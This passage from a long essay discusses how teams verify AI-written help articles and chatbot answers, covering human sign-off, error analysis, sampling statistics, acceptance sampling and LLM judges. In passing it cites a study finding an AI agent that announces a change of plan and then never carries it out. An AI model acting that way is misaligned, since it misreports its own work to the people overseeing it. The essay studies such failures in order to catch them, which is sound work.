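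The law is therefore less strict than Willison, though both require somebody to answer for the text. A publisher that doesn't want to review its articles can label them instead. The reviewer also doesn't have to belong to the producing team, since academic peer review, which outsiders often carry out, counts under the guidelines. A team could comply with the law by giving unread drafts to an expert fact-checker, a practice Willison calls an anti-pattern.

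### When there is too much to read

The most common objection is that models produce more than people can read. Osmani says the idea that a human reads every line of code is "over", and he reports that teams already merge some code unread. He would match the amount of checking to the damage a mistake could do. A small configuration change would get an automated check and a glance, while a change to a payment system would get tests, two AI reviewers, a security check and a human who knows the system.

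Someone who holds the strict view can reply that the team chose the volume, and that if it can check only 500 articles this quarter, it should publish only 500. This is often possible for fixed content. At the pace of Microsoft's old review team, one person would need about 17 months to check 2,000 articles, which is expensive, but many companies could afford it. But customers would go without the other 1,500 articles in the meantime. If 97% of those contain no serious error, many customers would be better off having them, except where a mistake could destroy their work.

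Another reply is that checking code doesn't have to mean reading every line. Willison (2025) wrote in October that a key skill might be sensing when you don't need to review every line closely, a thought he called "deeply uncomfortable". By August 2026, Willison (2026) was arguing that looking over every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of his March rule, but it fits his original demand for proof that the code works, because running code often gives better proof than reading it.

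Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang go further in an October 2026 account of how the team behind Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reviews its work. Willison quotes this account too. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for two other questions, what could go wrong and which check would catch it. In the process they describe, the model has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a person looks at them.

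How far this applies to help articles depends on what a program can test. A script could open the product and confirm that every menu an article mentions exists, but one that detects a missing warning would be much harder to write.

### Answers that nobody can read first

The strict view does not apply directly to a chatbot that writes a new answer for each customer. One option is to forbid answers that nobody has checked. LLVM, for example, bans agents that act in its discussions without human approval, including automated review tools that post unchecked comments. A company could likewise have support staff read every reply before sending it. But customers would have to wait, and the company would lose much of the saving that made it want a chatbot.

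Alternatively, the team can check the instructions, the source documents and a set of trial answers before the first customer arrives. This is a sensible requirement, but the team can then no longer claim that someone has vouched for each text.

### Blind spots and empty sign-offs

Authors often overlook their own mistakes. A producing team didn't write the model's sentences, so it may notice errors that an author would miss. But the team did choose the model's instructions and sources, and it can miss errors that come from those choices. If it gave the model an old manual and then checks the articles against the same manual, it will approve every mention of a menu that the software no longer has.

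Willison and LLVM answer this by having the team check first and someone else check second. Edward Yang, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch and blogs as ezyang, explains what the second reader is for in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*. He wants authors to fix the mechanical problems before he sees the code. If one remains, either the author didn't read the code or the two of them disagree about how it should look, and he uses the review to settle that disagreement. He also expects more of authors than he used to, because they can easily have a model try again until the result is obviously correct.

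A support agent who talks to customers every day would make a good second reader for a help article. Many companies won't have one to spare, and then the problems the producing team overlooks will reach customers.

The team may also sign off without reading carefully. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes Matt Birchler's bet that at least 80% of people who say they read every line their AI agents write do not. Reece adds that he skims more than he used to and no longer reads the tests. Neither Birchler's guess nor Reece's account of his own habits measures how common skimming is. But reviewers have an obvious incentive to skim, since a sign-off takes a second and looks the same whether or not anyone read the text.

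Willison suggests asking for evidence, such as notes on how the sender tested the change or a video of it working. A model can write plausible notes, so a recording or a result that someone else can reproduce is better evidence. To test reviewers, a manager could also plant errors in the articles, as software testers do in code. If the planted errors are typical, a reviewer who reads the articles and catches 60% of errors would miss all five planted errors only about 1% of the time. A reviewer who misses all five probably hasn't read the articles, or needs a better source to check them against.

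### A weaker duty

If a full check is too much work, the team could instead read a fair sample and state what it checked. The programmer Mike McQuaid (2026) allows something similar among coworkers. He agrees with Willison that nobody should send them AI code without reviewing it, but says it is sometimes fine to explain how you tested it and why a review isn't necessary, for example because the script will run only once. He doesn't extend this exception to code sent to open-source maintainers. A coworker, unlike a stranger, probably knows the sender well enough to judge the explanation.

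For the help articles, the team might tell the support department: "We followed the steps in 100 articles picked at random, and in another 40 about deleting or restoring data. We corrected three serious errors. Nobody has read the other 1,860." This answers much of the original argument for checking everything, because the support department knows what work remains, a named team is accountable for the statement, and the team vouches only for what it knows.

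A customer needs more specific information, because they can't tell from an average for the whole batch whether anyone tested the article they are reading. The company could put "Steps tested on 3 December 2026" at the top of the 140 articles and "Written by AI, not yet tested" at the top of the rest.

But being honest about the unread articles doesn't correct them, and 57 of the 60 serious errors would remain. To correct more without reading everything, the team has to use the three errors it found to find similar ones.

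## The view that a team should read until nothing new appears

The three errors are more useful if the team treats each one as an example of a mistake the model makes repeatedly, like mentioning the missing Tools menu. On this view, the team needs to read only enough of the 2,000 articles to learn how the model goes wrong, and fix each problem at its cause. It can stop at *saturation*, when further reading turns up nothing new.

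### Open coding and axial coding

Husain and Shankar teach a version of this called *error analysis*. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) describes its current form, in which a team starts by gathering about 100 *traces*. A trace is the full record of one session with an AI application, including what the user asked, what the application looked up and what it answered. For a help article, the trace would be the instructions to the model, the pages of the manual it received and the finished text. The traces should be diverse, so the team would include articles of different lengths and on different topics, such as billing and files.

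Someone who knows the product then works alone, reading at least the first 30 and writing free-form notes about anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. Social scientists call this *open coding*, where a "code" is a short label for a piece of text. *AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed checklist first, because reviewers who concentrate on a list overlook problems that aren't on it, and because people change their minds about what a good output is as they read more. The notes should also cover problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing product feature. The reader should leave the causes for later. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) suggests noting the first failure in a long session, since an early mistake often causes the later ones.

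The next step is *axial coding*, in which the reader groups the notes into failure modes and counts the failures in each. "Tools menu doesn't exist" and "Settings page has moved" might both go under "describes an old version of the product". A language model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them. In Husain and Shankar's example, a model groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login problems, although they need different fixes.

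Once the reader has reviewed the first 30 traces, an AI agent can search the rest for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar don't use the agent earlier because its guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would recognise. This worry seems reasonable given that the translators left planted error marks in place, although those marks seemed to come from a person.

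### How much to read, and how often

Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing as long as new traces reveal new failure modes or change existing ones. At the pace they give for a first look, reviewing 100 outputs would take 1 to 2.5 hours. Annotating all 2,000 articles would take months, and this difference explains much of the method's appeal.

A team needs to read a chatbot's outputs repeatedly, because users keep asking new things. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), on Husain's website hamel.dev, recommends reading 100 or more fresh traces per review cycle, with cycles typically lasting two to four weeks. Between cycles, it recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones such as very long conversations or sessions where the user had to retry. As the smallest workable routine, *AI Evals* suggests reading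 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change.

These rules come from practice, not experiments. *AI Evals* calls its advice "sharp opinions", and that advice is based on experience, including work with more than 50 companies that Husain and Shankar (2026) mention in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*. They don't offer an experiment showing that teams that read 30 traces alone do better than teams that read 15.

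### Deciding that nothing is new

Saturation comes from grounded theory, a method for building theories from observations that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. Social scientists still disagree about what saturation means. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, identified four approaches to it and found that researchers used the term inconsistently.

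*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* collects several definitions of saturation. Under one, researchers reach saturation when new material hardly changes their list of codes. Under another, they reach it when every code has appeared in the sample at least once. A team wants to meet the second definition but can only observe whether it has met the first, because it doesn't know what is missing from its list.

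Studies of AI failures use observable stopping rules. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reported saturation when its full set of 150 cases required no categories beyond those from an earlier stage. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) required 50 consecutive errors without a new code, and *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) required two consecutive batches of 50 traces without one.

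Some interviewers stop when the percentage of new codes is low enough, commonly 5% or less. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian care homes, calculated this percentage by dividing the number of new codes in each later group of interviews by the number of codes in the first set. By this rule, a team that found 20 failure modes in its first 30 articles and one more in the next 10 could stop. But an interview touches on many themes, while a help article may contain one error or none. A failure mode present in 5% of articles would be absent from a random set of 10 about 60% of the time.

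### What a given number of outputs can reveal

The same calculation works for any sample size. If a failure mode is present in a share *f* of outputs, the chance that one random output doesn't have it is 1 − *f*, and the chance that none of *n* outputs has it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of outputs with the failure mode | Appears in 30 outputs | Appears in 100 outputs | Appears in 300 outputs |
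|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Reading 100 outputs is therefore a sensible way to find common failure modes, but it is much less dependable for rare ones, especially when there are several. If the model had ten failure modes, each in 1% of the articles, a reader of 100 articles would see about six of them and have about a 1% chance of seeing all ten.

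The table's figures also hold only if the reader notices every failure. If the reader catches 60% of failures, as assumed earlier, they will notice a failure mode present in 3% of outputs in only 1.8% of outputs, and the chance of finding it in 100 outputs drops from 95% to 84%. The chance of finding an omission could be far lower.

A low error rate causes a different problem, because a team that stops after 50 articles without a new kind of serious error might stop before finding its first one. If 3% of the help articles contain serious errors, a run of 50 will have none about 22% of the time, and a reader who catches 60% of errors will find none about 40% of the time. The studies of AI failures mostly avoided this problem by applying their rules to cases already known to be failures.

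### Estimating what is still unseen

A reader can use the failures already found to estimate how many of the next ones will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't seen.

Suppose the reader has noted 40 failures, most of them minor, and six failure modes contain only one failure each. Now imagine that any one of the 40, picked at random, had been the last to turn up. It would have been new to the reader only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 6 out of 40. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next failure will behave like the last one:

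share of further failures that will be of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures seen = 6/40 = 15%

If the 40 failures came from 100 articles, with at most one per article, about 6% of further articles should contain a new kind of failure. That might be more than a reader would expect after finding nothing new in the last 20 articles.

With only 40 failures, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same method to study why models invent facts, quotes a bound on the method's error that holds however the kinds are distributed. For 40 failures and 95% confidence, the bound is 83 percentage points either way, so it shows only that the true share is below 98%. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the 15% should still be treated as a sign that there is more to find, not as a measurement.

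The result also depends on how finely the reader sorts the failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) points out that merging categories can only make coverage look better. If the reader merged the six single failures into three pairs, no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall from 15% to zero without anyone reading another article. A team can reach saturation at any time by using vague enough categories. To prevent that, it could count two failures as the same kind only if the same fix would prevent both.

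Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) used that definition in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* to study how long a developer would have to keep reading. A language model found failures in 738 of 4,961 real sessions with AI coding agents. A program that grouped similar descriptions sorted these failures into 538 kinds, so most kinds were very rare. The researchers then simulated a tester who draws sessions at random. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at about 15%, fell slowly, and was below 10% after 3,000 sessions.

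They also worked out a stopping rule for a tester who decides after every session whether to continue. An ordinary error bound can mislead this tester, because there are many chances to stop when the figure happens to look good. The rule works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit, say 10%. In a simple version, the tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.05 after each session without a new kind of failure, and multiplies it by 0.55 after each session with one. When the stake reaches 20, the tester can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. A session with a new kind of failure cancels the gains from about 12 sessions without one.

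Li and colleagues used a more elaborate version and needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to reach that point. Coding agents do many different things, and a model that writes help articles from one manual should have far fewer ways to fail. But a 10% limit would be useless for serious errors in the help articles, because only 3% of the articles contain one. For a 1% limit, the simple version with the largest possible bets would need about 300 consecutive articles without a new kind of serious error.

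### Searching for failures distorts the counts

Husain and Shankar have the agent direct the reader to the most informative traces, which is a good way to find failures but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Suppose 30 of the 2,000 articles mention the missing menu. The reader finds one of them among 60 random articles, the agent searches for the menu's name, and the reader confirms 20 more. The menu now appears in 21 of the 80 articles reviewed, or 26%, but in only 1.5% of the whole batch.

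The search can also produce saturation too early, because an agent that looks for known failures will mostly return known failures, and new ones will stop appearing even if some remain. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, acknowledge that a program trained to flag failures is biased towards problems it can already detect, and that user complaints miss problems users don't report. They recommend keeping some random traces in every batch. The team can then use the random traces to count failures and decide when to stop, and the rest to collect examples.

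A team that knows how much it favoured each article can correct for that instead. If it picked articles about deleting data at three times their normal rate, each failure in them should count as a third of a failure. Li and colleagues proved that their stopping rule still holds with such weights. When they drew short sessions twice as often as long ones, testing took only about 100 to 200 more sessions. But the team has to know how likely each article was to be picked, and it doesn't know this when an agent chooses whatever looks interesting.

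### A reader who has stopped noticing

A reader may also stop finding new failures because they are tired or have grown used to the model's habits. After 80 articles that all promise an email the product never sends, the promise may start to look normal. Nobody could distinguish this from real saturation by looking only at the notes.

Husain and Shankar would rather have a reader investigate a few failures carefully than rush through many. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that rechecks earlier traces whenever the reader identifies a new pattern, which helps find failures the reader missed before learning to recognise them. A more direct way to check whether someone has read enough is to give a colleague 30 articles that person has finished, without their notes. If the colleague finds a failure mode that isn't on the first reader's list, the first reader stopped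 too soon.

A model could act as that colleague. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that does the open and axial coding and stops after two consecutive rounds with few new categories. They compared its categories with lists that human experts had made from about 500 sessions on each of three sets of tasks. The system recovered about three-quarters of the experts' failure modes on two sets and 91% on the third. It also found failure modes missing from the experts' lists, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and then never carrying it out.

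These percentages are approximate because another model judged which categories matched, and Lu and colleagues advise treating the system's categories as hypotheses for people to check. Still, the result supports using a model as a second reader after a person has finished. It also supports keeping the human reader, because on two of the three sets the system missed about a quarter of what the experts had found.

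### Knowing which errors exist, but not how common they are

Even a careful reader of random articles who reaches saturation has only a list of failure modes. If a model made the same three mistakes in half of its articles, the reader would reach saturation within a dozen or so. With a model that made 50 different mistakes, each in a different one of its 2,000 articles, the reader would keep finding new mistakes almost to the end, although 97.5% of the articles would be fine. Customers would be much better off with the second model if the mistakes were equally serious.

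A list of failure modes also doesn't show how much harm the ones missing from it could do. Li and colleagues say this about their own method, which treats a new kind of typing error the same as a new way to delete a database. The team can partly make up for this by reading every article about deleting or overwriting data, whatever the random sample shows.

Husain and Shankar could reply that error analysis is meant to help a team decide what to fix and which automatic checks to build. The method suits that purpose, and the notes can later serve as labelled examples for testing an LLM judge. But a team about to publish 2,000 articles also wants to know how many of them are wrong. If only the first 30 articles it read were chosen at random, it would find no serious errors in those 30 at least 40% of the time, even if 60 of the 2,000 had them.

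## The view that the sample size should be computed

Thirty random articles are too few to show how many of the 2,000 are wrong, and the team could have worked that out before reading any. On this view, the team should first decide what it needs to know, such as whether more than 1% of the articles contain a serious error, and how sure it wants to be. It can then calculate how many articles to read, and it should read that many even if it reaches saturation long before.

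Few people who check AI data compute their sample size. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, studied how researchers check the labels that annotators attach to training data, and found only a few papers that reported an error rate. All of these papers gave a single figure with no margin of error, and those that checked only a sample didn't justify its size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 papers presenting AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

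Another habit is to check a fixed percentage, say 10%. That is 5 articles from a batch of 50, which is almost useless, and 12,500 from a batch of 125,000, which is probably far too many. Precision depends mainly on how many articles the team reads, and much less on what percentage of the batch that is.

### How many articles to read

Suppose a share *p* of all outputs would pass. Score each output 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, which measures how far a sample's pass rate typically lands from the true one. In a large sample, the two are within 1.96 standard errors of each other about 95% of the time. With *z* = 1.96, the margin of error ε is therefore

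ε = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/ε²

Rudd and colleagues recommend this formula for testing AI systems. In their example, a developer expects a pass rate of 80% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points. That takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 outputs.

The developer has to guess *p* before reading anything. With no idea what *p* is, the safe guess is 50%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there, and the required sample size rises to 385. In *IncompeBench*, Clavié, Turner and colleagues (2026) had people check 385 of the more than 125,000 labels a model had assigned to pairs of songs and search queries.

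The 2,000 help articles need slightly fewer, because every article the team reads leaves one fewer to guess about. For a batch of *N* outputs, the corrected number is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*) = 385/(1 + 384/2,000) ≈ 323

The correction doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no complete list of answers to draw from.

A sample of 323 articles has a margin of 5 points, which is far too wide for rare errors. If the team found errors in 3% of its sample, a range of 5 points either way would cover anything from almost no bad articles to 160 of the 2,000. The team would have to read 718 articles to measure an error rate of about 3% to within one point, and 1,383 to measure it to within half a point. At the pace of Microsoft's old review team, one person would need six months to read 718 articles.

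### Intervals for small samples

The formula relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a sample contains only a few errors. With one error in 100 articles, it gives a range of −1% to 3% for the error rate. If the reviewer finds no errors, it gives a margin of error of zero, even though the other 1,900 articles haven't been checked.

Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval instead. If a reviewer finds 5 errors in 100 outputs, the interval runs from about 1.6% to about 11%. If the true error rate were at the upper end, a sample of 100 would contain five or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, the sample would contain five or more only 2.5% of the time. Exact intervals tend to be a little wider than necessary, which Klie and colleagues consider better than being too narrow.

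A Bayesian interval starts with an assumption about how plausible each error rate is before the review, then updates it with the results. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) reports one for a program in which a model describes the behaviour of fictional characters. A reviewer checked 100 of the model's annotations on *The Simpsons Movie* and rated 95 as completely correct. The interval ran from 89% to 98%, so it extended further below 95% than above it. The bell-curve formula would have given 91% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for omissions, because the reviewer judged only the annotations the model had produced.

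*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval in simulations with 3 to 100 test questions. In the small samples, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, an adjusted version of the bell-curve formula, contained the true value as often as they should. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap for samples under 100. This popular method repeatedly resamples the outputs already read. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 outputs.

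For the help articles, finding two errors in a random sample of 100 gives an exact confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%, or between 5 and 140 of the 2,000. The true number, 60, is within that range, but a manager might publish a batch with 5 bad articles and refuse to publish one with 140. The interval is also valid only if the reviewer noticed every error in the sample.

### When the reviewer finds no errors

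A clean sample is easy to over-interpret, and there is a quick way to work out how much it shows. If a share *p* of the outputs contain an error, a random sample of *n* has none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a reviewer finds no errors in n outputs, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No errors in 100 outputs means an error rate of at most about 3%, and no errors in 300 means at most about 1%. If the reviewer finds one error, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two errors it becomes about 6.3.

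The rule also needs a correction for reviewers who miss errors. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the chance that an article contains an error and the reviewer notices it is 0.6*p*, so the limit becomes 3/(0.6 × *n*). If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 articles, the limit on the error rate is then about 1.7% instead of 1%, which means up to 33 bad articles in the batch. With a catch rate of 30%, the limit is 3.3%. Since the catch rate is an estimate, a cautious team would use a low figure.

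Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. Suppose the team wants to be 95% sure that no more than one of its 2,000 articles could destroy a customer's data. Even with a reviewer who never misses an error, it would have to read about 1,550 articles without finding a dangerous one. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, reading all 2,000 once wouldn't be enough, because if two articles were dangerous, the reviewer would miss both 16% of the time. The team would do better to pick out the articles that involve deleting data and have several people test those.

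### Passing or rejecting a whole batch

A team only needs to decide whether to publish, and that can take less reading than estimating its error rate precisely enough to tell 2.1% from 2.6%. Klie and colleagues therefore propose acceptance sampling, which engineers developed for deciding whether to ship goods.

Suppose the team accepts an error rate of 1% and wants to stop a batch with 5%. It reads 100 random articles and releases the batch if at most two fail. At an error rate of 1%, the chances of finding zero, one and two failures are 36.6%, 37.0% and 18.5%, so the batch passes 92% of the time. At 5%, the chances are 0.6%, 3.1% and 8.1%, so it passes 12% of the time. Here are the results for other error rates, and for a reviewer who misses some errors.

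| True error rate | Batch passes if the reviewer catches every error | Batch passes if the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 98% |
| 2% | 68% | 88% |
| 3% | 42% | 73% |
| 5% | 12% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 6% |

Every missed error makes the batch more likely to pass, so a rule can be more lenient than it looks. The 2,000 help articles, with their 3% error rate, would pass nearly three times out of four. The team could roughly restore the figures in the first column by reading 167 articles and still allowing only two failures.

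Designing a rule means doing this calculation in reverse. The team picks an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, along with two risks, α for rejecting a good batch and β for passing a bad one. It then looks for a sample size *n* and a maximum number of failures *c* that satisfy both conditions:

chance of at most *c* failures at the acceptable rate ≥ 1 − α

chance of at most *c* failures at the unacceptable rate ≤ β

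The search starts at *c* = 0 and raises *c* by one until some *n* works. In a strict example from Klie and colleagues, a batch of 1,000 items with 1% errors should pass at least 99% of the time, and one with 3% errors should pass at most 10% of the time. Their plan is to inspect 428 items and pass the batch if at most 8 are wrong. The sample is such a large share of the batch because error rates of 1% and 3% are hard to tell apart.

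The risk β is the chance that a bad batch passes. It is easy to confuse with the chance that a batch that passed is bad, which also depends on how common bad batches are. Suppose a reviewer who catches every error follows the rule of reading 100 and allowing two failures. If one batch in ten has 5% errors and the rest have 1%, only about 1.4% of the batches that pass are bad. If nine in ten have 5% errors, just over half of those that pass are bad. A team with a new, untested prompt should therefore trust a pass less than a team whose last twenty batches were good.

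### Stopping early

A reviewer can often tell that a batch is very good or very bad long before reaching the end of the sample. In sequential sampling, the reviewer checks after each item whether the evidence is already strong enough to pass or reject the batch. Klie and colleagues calculate that this can cut the reading by up to about half compared with estimating the error rate.

They also ran 1,000 simulated inspections on each of two well-known datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences in which annotators marked names, 6.4% of the sentences contained a labelling error. Almost every simulated inspection under the strict rules rejected the dataset. The sequential method required checking 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample and at least 803 for estimating the error rate.

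The saving was smaller for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Its error rate of 2.0% fell between the acceptable 1% and the unacceptable 3%. The sequential method needed 462 reviews on average, compared with 682 for the fixed sample, and the verdicts were mixed. Under looser rules and with no upper limit on the number of reviews read, the sequential method needed 620, about twice as many as the fixed sample. Klie and colleagues recommend setting a limit. The simulated inspectors recognised every error, so real inspectors, who miss some, would need to read more for the same protection.

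The team has to choose its stopping rule before it starts, because drawing new samples after a failure makes a bad batch more likely to pass. A batch with 5% errors has a 12% chance of passing on one sample of 100, but a 31% chance of passing on at least one of three. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes rules for when an AI agent may adopt changes to itself, allows further sampling only if it was planned in advance or if the statistics account for repeated sampling. After a rejection, the team should fix the articles, or read them all as Western Electric's workshops did, before it samples again.

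### Sampling by risk

The calculations apply to one batch from one process. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, warns against mixing output from different workflows in one batch, because each workflow has its own error rate. If a company combined its help articles with summaries of support calls, the overall error rate might not be accurate for either.

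Error rates can also differ within a batch. *OmniCoT* (2026), a set of 20,560 questions about panoramic images, includes a check of 348 random questions and their answers. The estimated accuracy was between 95.4% and 98.9%, which implies about 10 wrong answers. Three of them were among the 48 questions about relative angles, an error rate of 6.25%. This higher rate could easily be chance, because an exact interval for 3 out of 48 runs from about 1% to 17%. Clavié and colleagues found a larger gap. Human checkers agreed with the model 99% of the time when it had labelled a song as irrelevant to a search, but only 83% when it had chosen the lowest grade of relevance.

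To learn about a particular group of articles, the team has to sample enough of that group. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 articles explain how to delete or overwrite data. A random sample of 100 would include about 10 of them, and even if all 10 were fine, up to a quarter of the 200 could be wrong. The team could instead read 100 of the 200 risky articles and 100 of the other 1,800, which statisticians call stratified sampling.

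It must then weight the results by the size of each group. If 6 of the 100 risky articles fail and 2 of the 100 others do, the error rate for the whole batch is

0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%

Simply dividing the 8 failures by the 200 articles would give 4%. Stratifying this way makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points instead of 2.1 for 200 articles drawn at random from the whole batch. That seems acceptable, because reviewers read five times as many of the articles that can cause someone to lose files.

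### Sentences from the same article

Errors often come in groups. An article based on an old manual may have five wrong sentences, and the next article none. When this happens, a team that checks every sentence in 100 articles of 30 sentences each has less evidence about the error rate than 3,000 independently chosen sentences would give.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are scattered at random among the sentences and 1 if each article is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* sentences per article, the number of sentences has to be divided by

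1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

A correlation of 0.1 makes this 3.9, so the 3,000 sentences give only as much information as about 770 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they give as much as 100. Klie and colleagues take the same precaution with names that annotators have marked within sentences. They count each whole sentence as right or wrong, because the marks within a sentence often depend on each other.

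The simplest solution is to treat the article as the unit. It does no harm if several articles share a mistake, as long as the team picks articles at random from the complete list rather than reading, for example, the first 100 the model wrote, which might all be about invoices.

### After the prompt or model changes

The error rate found in a sample holds only for articles produced by the same system. If the team changes the prompt and has the model rewrite all 2,000 articles, the old rate no longer applies, since even a small change in the prompt's wording can alter the output. If the model rewrites only 200 articles, the team can draw a new sample from those 200 and keep its earlier results for the rest, provided it recorded which articles it had read.

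Showing that the new version is better takes far more reading than checking whether it is acceptable. Suppose the error rate falls from 3% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 95% confidence level, the team needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99)/(0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

articles from each version. With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, it needs almost 1,300. So a team that finds three errors in 100 old articles and one in 100 new ones has learned very little about which version is better.

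*Evidence-Governed Adoption* has a useful "inconclusive" category for such results, alongside pass and fail. An inconclusive change leaves the old version in place, just as a failed one does, but the rules require separate records of the two because an inconclusive change may deserve a larger test. For the help articles, keeping the old version might be the wrong default if the new prompt fixes a mistake the team has already confirmed, such as the missing menu.

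### One correct answer doesn't certify the next

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a correct answer during testing doesn't guarantee a correct one tomorrow.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured how much leading models' scores fall when the models must be right consistently. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four closely related versions. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and the related versions, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could all do the tasks.

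Much of this drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, independently, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. A customer who asks one question still has a 97% chance of a correct answer. But a company whose chatbot explains file recovery to thousands of customers shouldn't conclude from one good answer that the chatbot will reliably explain it correctly.

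The exact percentages don't apply to a help chatbot. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong in testing, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A chatbot answering ordinary written questions from good documentation might be more consistent, though its questions may be harder than counting mugs.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends running each prompt at least three times when testing whether a model will refuse it. The study ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. A single run disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts.

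However, repeating questions leaves less time to read answers to new ones. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.6, then 300 answers to 100 questions, three for each, give about as much information as 136 independent answers. To estimate the overall error rate, the team should ask 300 different questions once each. To find out whether the chatbot is dependable on a dangerous topic, such as deleting an account, it should ask the same few questions many times and in different words.

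### Future questions and tolerable errors

One fair criticism is that the calculation depends on a sample that resembles future use, which is hard to get for a chatbot. Suppose 300 test answers are all correct, which would normally mean an error rate of at most 1%. If a fifth of next month's questions are about a new feature that no test question covered, that limit doesn't apply to them. If the chatbot got all of them wrong, the overall error rate could be almost 21%.

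A more representative sample helps more here than a larger one. Once the chatbot is running, the team can draw test questions at random from real customer questions. Rudd and colleagues suggest sorting questions into categories to see whether the test set matches real use, and comparing test scores with customer satisfaction. If the scores are high but customers are unhappy, the test set is probably missing something. Complaints alone are not a representative sample, because people mostly send feedback after a bad experience.

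The other missing input is a tolerable error rate, which tianpan.co calls "a negotiated business number, not a statistical one". It depends on the cost of errors and of reading time. A team could abuse this by deciding how much it wants to read, then picking an error rate that makes that amount look scientifically justified.

But a team that refuses to name a tolerable error rate still has one in effect. Suppose it usually reads 20 articles and publishes the batch if it finds nothing wrong. If 5% of the articles in a batch had serious errors, the team would still publish it 36% of the time with a reviewer who caught every serious error, and 54% of the time with one who caught 60% of them. A manager would still have to judge whether that is acceptable, but may well ask for more than 20 articles after seeing those numbers.

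## The view that an LLM judge can read everything if people check the judge

A manager who wants more than 20 of the 2,000 articles checked can have an LLM judge read them all instead of finding more human readers. On this view, people should spend their time measuring how often the judge is wrong.

### Building a judge

Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure mode that needs a judge. Each judge checks for one failure mode and returns a pass or a fail. According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is asking a single judge to catch many kinds of error. If an ordinary program can do the check, as with the missing Tools menu, the team doesn't need a judge. A judge is better suited to deciding whether an article warns readers before a step they can't undo.

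An expert first labels the articles as passes or fails. The team then splits them into three sets:

- **Examples (10–20%).** These can go into the judge's instructions.
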